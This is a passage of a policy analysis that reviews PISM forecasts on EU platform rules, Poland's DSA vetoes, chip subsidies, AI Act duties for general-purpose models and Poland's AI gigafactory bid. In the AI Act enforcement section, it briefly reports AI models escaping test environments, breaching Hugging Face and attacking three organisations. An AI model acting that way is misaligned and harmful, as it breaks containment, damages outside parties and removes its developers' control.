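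The forecast was reasonable for the first two years. The EU–US Trade and Technology Council, the forum Makowska had in mind, kept meeting until April 2024. It appears to have lapsed since, and Congress has passed no equivalent of the DMA. Under Donald Trump, the US government has criticised the DSA openly and often. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the law, from entering the country. That month, the US trade representative threatened European service companies, including SAP and Spotify, with fees or restrictions. Money.pl's *Biały Dom po stronie Muska. Jest reakcja Brukseli* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Justice Department sought to join X's side in the company's lawsuit against its €120 million fine.

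Makowska had tied the risk to particular amendments, such as Parliament's higher thresholds. The dispute has since become much broader, and different thresholds would probably not have prevented it. The Commission has kept imposing fines despite the dispute. *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal, noted the risk of further tension with Washington. The fines are far below the legal maximum, which may reflect caution towards the United States, but the Commission could have other reasons.

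### Poland's two vetoes

Under the DSA, each member state had to appoint a digital services coordinator by February 2024. The coordinator receives complaints from users and supervises platforms established in the country, except for the duties that the Commission enforces against the very largest platforms. Poland missed the deadline, and in May 2025 the Commission took it and four other states to the Court of Justice. The Polish government temporarily gave the job, with limited powers, to the president of UKE, the telecoms regulator, according to UKE's *Digital Services Coordinator*.

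President Karol Nawrocki vetoed the first implementing bill in January 2026. According to Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes Orwellian law allowing blocking of online content* (2026), the bill would have let UKE and the National Broadcasting Council order the blocking of content such as criminal threats, child abuse or hate speech. The content's author would have had 14 days to object, and a court would then have reviewed the decision. The content would have stayed online until the deadline passed.

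Nawrocki called this "administrative censorship" and said an objection within 14 days was no substitute for real judicial review. The government replied that the veto protected "paedophiles and scammers". Human-rights groups had criticised an earlier draft that did not let authors respond, but 132 experts signed an appeal supporting the final bill.

Seavon (2026), in *Poland's DSA Veto Shows How National Politics Can Stall EU Tech Rules*, thought President Nawrocki's argument resembled American attacks on the DSA. Verfassungsblog's *Lost in Translation* (2026) traced the argument to American ideas about free speech and found it unconvincing. Nawrocki had a point about procedure, because an author who missed the deadline would have lost the automatic route to a judge. But the bill gave authors much more protection than the word "censorship" suggests.

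The government then split the bill in two. In September, Nawrocki signed the first part, which made UKE's president the permanent coordinator, as UKE (2026) announced. It took effect on 6 November. Users can now complain to UKE, but a complaint does not automatically restore a deleted post or a blocked account. A UKE official told Rzeczpospolita, in *Platformy społecznościowe już nie będą bezkarne. Nowe prawo wchodzi w życie* (2026), that a complaint lets UKE examine whether the platform is following the DSA.

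Makowska had worried about overlapping powers between Brussels and the member states. Within Poland, UKE also shares the work with the consumer protection authority and the broadcasting council. The July text of the bill published by the Sejm (2026), the lower house of parliament, has the prime minister settle disputes between UKE and the consumer authority over which of them is responsible.

In November, Nawrocki vetoed the second part, which contained the blocking powers. It would have allowed police or prosecutors to request the immediate blocking of content that incites suicide or accepts a contract to commit murder. Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes law on removing harmful online content, warning of "censorship"* (2026) reports that Poland has still not fully implemented the DSA as a result. That may overstate what is missing, because Article 9 of the DSA regulates what a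 removal order must contain but leaves it to national law whether an official may issue one. The Commission sued in 2025 over the coordinator's appointment and powers and over penalties, and the September law may have settled much of that.

Makowska valued the DSA partly as a defence against Russian disinformation. The vetoes have a limited effect on this defence because the Commission supervises TikTok, X and Facebook directly. In December 2025 the Polish government asked the Commission to act over TikTok videos in which AI-generated young women called for Poland to leave the EU. In August 2026 the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked it to fine Meta €250 million. The lawyer Rafał Skibicki, interviewed in Rzeczpospolita's *Ekspert* (2026), considered the request largely political. It does not bind the Commission, though it may provide new evidence. Makowska wanted national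 authorities to have a larger role than this, and Poland took more than two and a half years after the deadline to fill the role it was given.

### Intel's cancelled plants

The EU was trying to attract foreign chipmakers, whereas its platform laws were meant to restrain foreign companies. According to Szydłowski, Europe made about 40% of the world's semiconductors in the 1990s but only about 10% by January 2022, and almost none of the most advanced ones. The Commission wanted to raise that share to 20% by 2030. It was negotiating with Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The talks with Intel, over a planned investment of €80 billion, had gone furthest.

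Poland had been among the favourites out of about 70 candidate sites. Experts cited in the Bulletin said that access to energy and the low share of green power counted against it. The German site that Szydłowski expected was in Saxony, close enough to the border for Polish companies to supply it. He advised Poland to speed up its energy and digital transformation to help it win similar projects later.

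In March 2022 Intel chose Magdeburg, in the neighbouring state of Saxony-Anhalt. In June 2023 it also announced a plant near Wrocław to assemble and test chips, worth up to $4.6 billion. Poland seemed about to get more than the Bulletin had expected, but the decision did not show that the country had overcome its energy problem, because assembling chips uses much less energy than making them. Germany offered about €10 billion in subsidies and Poland about PLN 7.4 billion. Intel, which was losing money, suspended both projects in September 2024 and cancelled them in July 2025. Its chief executive said the company had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand.

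Szydłowski had argued that a factory inside the EU would reduce dependence on foreign partners, partly because EU law would apply to it. The Bulletin did not address what would happen if Intel ran short of money or customers. Saxony did get a large new factory, which TSMC is building in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. Polish suppliers may still benefit as Szydłowski hoped, but with a different customer.

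The Intel plant also probably would not have helped European carmakers as much as he expected. It was to make some of the world's most advanced chips, while cars mostly use older types. Another PISM analyst, Dąbrowski (2022), reported in *Microchips and Semiconductors* that Ford had to store unfinished vehicles because of a shortage of 40 to 65 nanometre chips. Intel's European factory was meant for far smaller sizes.

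### The 20% target and Chips Act 2.0

The first Chips Act has produced some factories. *Beyond the European Chips Act* (Insisa, 2026) counts 11 for which the Commission has approved state aid, with total public and private investment of more than €31.5 billion. But the European Court of Auditors concluded in 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach its 20% target, and the Commission forecast 11.7% by 2030. Insisa attributes part of the problem to a wrong estimate of the EU's starting capacity and to unclear timetables.

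Competition from the United States made the target harder to reach. Dąbrowski had expected American subsidies to help US companies expand production in the EU as well. Insisa found that subsidies and political pressure instead drew investment away from Europe to the United States.

The Commission proposed a successor, Chips Act 2.0, on 3 June 2026. It puts more emphasis on demand, for example by using the construction of European data centres to create a market for European AI chips. Public buyers could also take security of supply into account. Parliament and the Council may still change the proposal.

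*Chips Act 2.0 and Europe's semiconductor objectives* (2026), published by the Bratislava institute CEIAS, includes a Central European assessment by Martin Weis of the Slovak University of Technology. The new proposal drops the 20% target, which remains only in the EU's separate Digital Decade programme, and Weis approves. He thinks the target was always a distraction for small states, which need support for the parts of the industry they already have. Slovakia has no silicon chip factory, but it packages power modules and makes gallium arsenide wafers.

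Weis sees the best opportunities in areas such as advanced packaging, where Europe is weak. None of the world's 20 largest companies that assemble, package and test chips for others has its headquarters in the EU. The plant Intel cancelled near Wrocław would have done this kind of work, so the proposal could offer Poland another way into the same part of the industry.

The money may again go elsewhere. The proposal relies on state aid and a European Competitiveness Fund that does not yet exist, and Weis fears the proposal will favour the few countries able to help pay for factories costing billions. Poland can afford more than Slovakia, as its offer to Intel showed, but that offer did not secure a plant. Supporting several smaller packaging and equipment firms would leave Poland less vulnerable if one company changed its plans.

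## General-purpose AI and the EU's AI investment strategy

Poland could attract European technology money by packaging chips or by hosting a very large computing centre for AI. Aleksandra Wójtowicz supports building such a centre, but thinks the EU's wider AI strategy copies an American one that Europe can't afford. Her points about money, electricity and chips are mostly sound, but her preference for specialised systems over general models is harder to defend after what general models achieved in 2026. PISM's analysts have written little about the AI Act's rules for general models.

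### Why the first draft had no rules for general models

Because the 2021 proposal classified AI by its use, it only required companies that supply models to cooperate with the companies that built tools on them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the 2023 deal, explains that the Commission was thinking of models trained for a single task, such as classifying images. It assumed that the toolmaker would get the information it needed from its supplier. Getting that information is much harder when the supplier is OpenAI and the toolmaker is one of thousands of customers.

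Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, wanted to leave general-purpose AI out of the law. France, which held the presidency next, proposed extending some of the high-risk duties to it. The Council adopted a version of France's proposal on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under the Council's text, a developer could have escaped the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Parliament moved more slowly, which gave it time to react to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it proposed that developers of general-purpose AI reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy, whatever the model's use.

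In the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral AI. Parliament's approach largely prevailed, according to Agence Europe. The law kept codes as a way for companies to show that they comply with it. *AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed the resulting code of practice.

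### What model providers must do

Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested each model and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

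The systemic-risk tier covers models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could do serious harm across the EU. Their providers must also test for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure their models against attack.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 calculations in total. A common way to estimate the number is:

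training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^25 calculations, three times the threshold. Training a model with 11 billion parameters, the size of the Polish model Bielik 11B, on a trillion tokens would take less than 1% of the threshold.

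Negotiators considered thresholds between 10^21 and 10^26. Any fixed number will become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power. The Commission can therefore change the threshold or put a model in the tier for other reasons, such as its number of business users. A provider can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

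Kolarz and Szydłowski wrote in 2021, too early to discuss these rules. Wójtowicz could have discussed them in her two 2026 papers, but both describe the Act mainly through its risk tiers. This weakens her argument in the Policy Paper that American companies develop products under light rules at home and then sell them in a market that "demands local companies meet much more stringent standards". The rules for general-purpose models apply to anyone who places one on the EU market, including the large American developers.

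### The first test of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face a formal investigation. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and was still assessing their replies on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected investigations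 to open in December or January.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that come from a model's development as well as its use. The answer may depend largely on whether the models involved were already on the market. If the exclusion covers every unreleased model, the Commission can do little under the Act about a dangerous one until its developer puts it on the market.

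### The AI Continent Action Plan

The Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025. It covers computing centres, data, companies' use of AI, skills and simpler regulation. The plan includes a network of AI factories, which are supercomputing centres where companies and researchers can train models. It also announced up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Much of the money is to come from InvestAI, a programme meant to raise €200 billion over five years, with €50 billion from public sources and €150 billion from private ones.

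Wójtowicz thought the plan unlikely to make the EU more competitive because it mostly collected existing projects. She noted in her Bulletin that month that only about 13.5% of EU companies used AI in 2024, and that the plan had no specific target for raising that share. She also thought it favoured generative AI, which produces text or images, and neglected systems that analyse data or support decisions. She saw further gaps in security and climate policy.

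The criticism about targets is fair for companies' use of AI, but the plan did set numerical targets for computing centres. The Bulletin also gives the cost of the gigafactories first as €20 billion and later as €200 billion. The first figure is correct, and the second is the total for InvestAI.

In its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, the Commission selected ten sectors for faster AI adoption, which partly addressed the complaint about uses. Wójtowicz's Policy Paper recommends that the Commission add others, "e.g. healthcare, industry, public administration, energy, defence and logistics", although the list already included healthcare, energy and defence.

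### The cost of following the United States

In the February 2026 Policy Paper, Wójtowicz argues that the EU has adopted the American assumption that more chips and data will produce a breakthrough. The EU has much less money to pursue one. From 2013 to 2023, private investors put about $486 billion into American AI companies and $76 billion into those in the EU. Public money can't close that gap. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, allocated €6.4 billion to AI from 2021 to 2024, while the investors in Stargate, an American data-centre project, planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years.

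Given these figures, the EU is unlikely to outspend the United States. It may still be able to afford a few competitive models, because the American total covers hundreds of companies and many kinds of product. Whether it should build them depends on how much it would lose by relying on foreign models, which Wójtowicz does not estimate.

Electricity is a further disadvantage, as industry in the EU has paid on average 50% more for it than in the US over the past decade. Wójtowicz writes that one gigafactory could use as much as several million households, which looks too high. A centre with 100,000 chips would need 200 megawatts if each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, drew 2 kilowatts. Running all year, it would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours, enough for roughly 500,000 households using 3,500 kilowatt-hours each. That is still a large demand in one place, and seven such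 centres would together use as much as several million households.

She expects the EU to meet some of the new demand with American gas, which would give Washington more influence over the EU. The risk is real, but she wrongly calls the United States the EU's leading gas supplier. She herself reports a US share of 16.5% in 2024, when Norway supplied about a third. The United States led only in liquefied gas.

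The most serious dependence is on chips. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, which China might attack or blockade, and the Chips Act has not changed this. American companies design many of the chips, and the Commission signed letters of intent with three of them, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre on the EU. A gigafactory would let the EU control who uses the computers and under what law, but not the supply of new ones.

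The existing AI factories have a different weakness. Wójtowicz cites a study of 13 of them by the think tank Interface, which found that nine worked in at least five sectors. Only HammerHAI in Stuttgart focused entirely on industries that suited its region, such as carmaking. Research institutions run most of the factories, so she doubts they will produce many commercial products.

### Wójtowicz's recommendations

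Wójtowicz wants the EU to plan the electricity supply before it builds more centres, and to consider large investments in nuclear power. She also recommends that each AI factory specialise. Several of her other proposals run into practical problems:

| Recommendation | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Spend at least 30% of InvestAI, about €60 billion, on uses in particular sectors | This is more than the whole public share, so private investors would have to agree |
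| Have a "European Artificial Intelligence Authority" verify training data twice | No such body exists; the AI Office is the closest |
| Invest in quantum computers, which might make today's data centres obsolete within a decade | They promise large gains on certain problems, but nobody has shown that they could replace AI chips |
| Keep sensitive data only under European jurisdiction | A server in Europe is not enough if an American company controls it |
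| Let Poland lead a joint AI strategy for Central and Eastern Europe | Neighbours also compete for the same investments |

The data proposal responds to Microsoft's testimony in the French Senate that it could not guarantee European data would never reach American authorities. Wójtowicz assigns the task to the European Data Protection Board. The Board can issue guidelines on existing law, but a general duty to store sensitive data with European providers would probably need new legislation.

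### Whether AI progress will stall

Wójtowicz argues that the EU should not make new generative models its main goal, relying partly on a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). She then states without qualification that current methods are insufficient, which a survey of opinions can't establish. A researcher can also doubt that scaling alone will be enough and still expect someone to find the missing methods soon.

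Wójtowicz also describes scaling mainly as adding more training data. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, attribute progress to data, computing power and better algorithms. They accept that by late 2024 developers had used most of the good text on the internet. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program or another model marks the answers, and the first model learns from the results. This suits mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but the skills may not carry over well to other work.

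The Policy Paper says that current models cannot do anything like real reasoning. That claim was doubtful in February 2026 and is untenable now. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. General models have also improved at paid work. In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. However, Epoch AI found the same month that none of six leading models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any of the tasks it tried. The models have not reached AGI as Wójtowicz defines it, but there is little sign that progress has stalled.

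Negele and colleagues find it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. The forecasts they review vary widely. One 2023 review put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 8% when it combined formal models, and at about 25% when it combined people's judgements. They recommend that the Commission's president order an independent study, ideally within six months, of how Europe should prepare.

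CFG's *AI Preparedness* instead recommends 20 measures chosen to be useful in five possible futures. In one, progress plateaus and countries compete mainly on how well they use AI, which is close to what Wójtowicz expects. In another, AI systems automate their own development. CFG agrees with her on raising private capital and reducing dependence on foreign energy and chips. But it also wants special zones with quick permits for data centres, and a joint institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with enough computing power to train leading models. She would put these investments second. CFG's own evaluators scored the measures, so the ranking reflects their judgement.

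Some of Wójtowicz's arguments depend on AI progress slowing. If general models keep improving, the next one may outperform a specialised medical or legal model at its own work. Her doubt that today's data centres will suit the technology in a few years also becomes less persuasive. Her arguments about electricity, gas, chips, capital and American access to data hold whether or not progress slows, and faster progress makes them more pressing. But they don't necessarily favour building less. If Europe is short of computing power, making electricity cheaper and permits faster would be just as reasonable.

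The case for spending on practical uses is still good even if progress continues. Hospitals and factories have to adapt their data and working methods before even a very capable model is useful to them. But the EU would need reliable access to such models, and a strategy that leaves general models to American companies makes that access harder to guarantee.

### Bielik, PLLuM and the Polish language

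Poland has two well-known families of language models, Bielik and PLLuM. A community around the SpeakLeash Foundation develops Bielik and has optimised it for Polish. Six scientific institutions, including Wrocław University of Science and Technology, developed PLLuM (the Polish Large Language Model), which the digital ministry released in February 2025. Its developers adapted it to the language of public administration, and the government planned to use it for an assistant in mObywatel, the state's mobile app for citizens.

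Wójtowicz sees these models as a basis for specialised systems and verified Polish data. That is sensible for public services, where officials may want to run a model on their own computers and need accurate Polish terminology. But the models show how specialised AI depends on general AI. Bielik's developers built early versions on models from Mistral, and PLLuM includes versions built on Mistral's models and on Llama, from the American company Meta. Adapting an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch, but the Polish teams then depend on foreign companies continuing to publish their models.

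Wójtowicz also writes that research has found Polish to be among the most precise languages for giving commands to AI. The claim comes from the OneRuler test, which Kim, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues presented in *One ruler to measure them all* (2025). They gave models long texts in 26 languages and asked them, for example, to find a hidden fact or list the most frequent words. Polish came first on the longest texts, with about 88% accuracy, and English came sixth with about 84%.

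The ranking measures how well models handle long documents in each language, not how precisely people can instruct them. In a separate test, the researchers varied the language of the instructions and accuracy changed by up to 20%, but they tried only a few languages. The results are also weak evidence that Polish models have a lasting advantage, since the models that did well in Polish were American and Chinese.

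### The Polish gigafactory bid

EuroHPC, the EU's joint body for supercomputing, chooses the sites for AI gigafactories through a competition and has not yet picked any. Wójtowicz wrote in February 2026 that the Polish government had decided that one would be built in Poland, but the government cannot decide this alone.

The competition opened on 30 July 2026 for up to seven centres. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU and member states are supposed to provide about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026). But Open Future found that the EU had firmly committed only about €1 billion, which it expected member states to match. Most of the remaining public money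 depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments have not yet agreed.

Poland's government committed €100 million in July to buy computing time, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa buduje potęgę AI. Polska chce inwestycji wartej ponad 10 mld zł* (2026). Private consortia would finance, build and run the centre, which would cost more than PLN 10 billion, so the Polish state's share would be around 4%. Such a small share limits the state's losses if the project fails, but also its ability to insist on the cybersecurity specialisation that Wójtowicz recommends. EuroHPC's call describes general computing services for researchers, public bodies and companies.

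Standerski, the deputy digital minister, said in September that he knew of three Polish consortia preparing bids, as wPolityce.pl's *Powstanie polsko-czeska gigafabryka AI. Jest porozumienie* (2026) reported. One is the property company DL Invest Group, which wants to build in Silesia. The Silesian University of Technology is helping it prepare the application, according to netTG.pl's *Gigafabryka AI na Śląsku*.

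Some of the regional cooperation that Wójtowicz wanted has begun, mostly on computing capacity. Lithuania announced a joint proposal with Poland in July, according to Lrytas' *Lietuva ir Lenkija kartu kuria Europos dirbtinio intelekto gigagamyklą* (2026), and the Czech Republic signed a memorandum with Poland in September. Poland has also joined six other states in EFAI, a project to speed up European AI development, as Benchmark.pl reported in *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

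EuroHPC has divided the competition into two lots. Bidding for Lot 2 closed on 3 December 2026. According to the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC extended the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures. It had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects each centre to start operating within 18 months of selection. If a Polish bid wins and construction stays on schedule, the centre could be running by late 2028.
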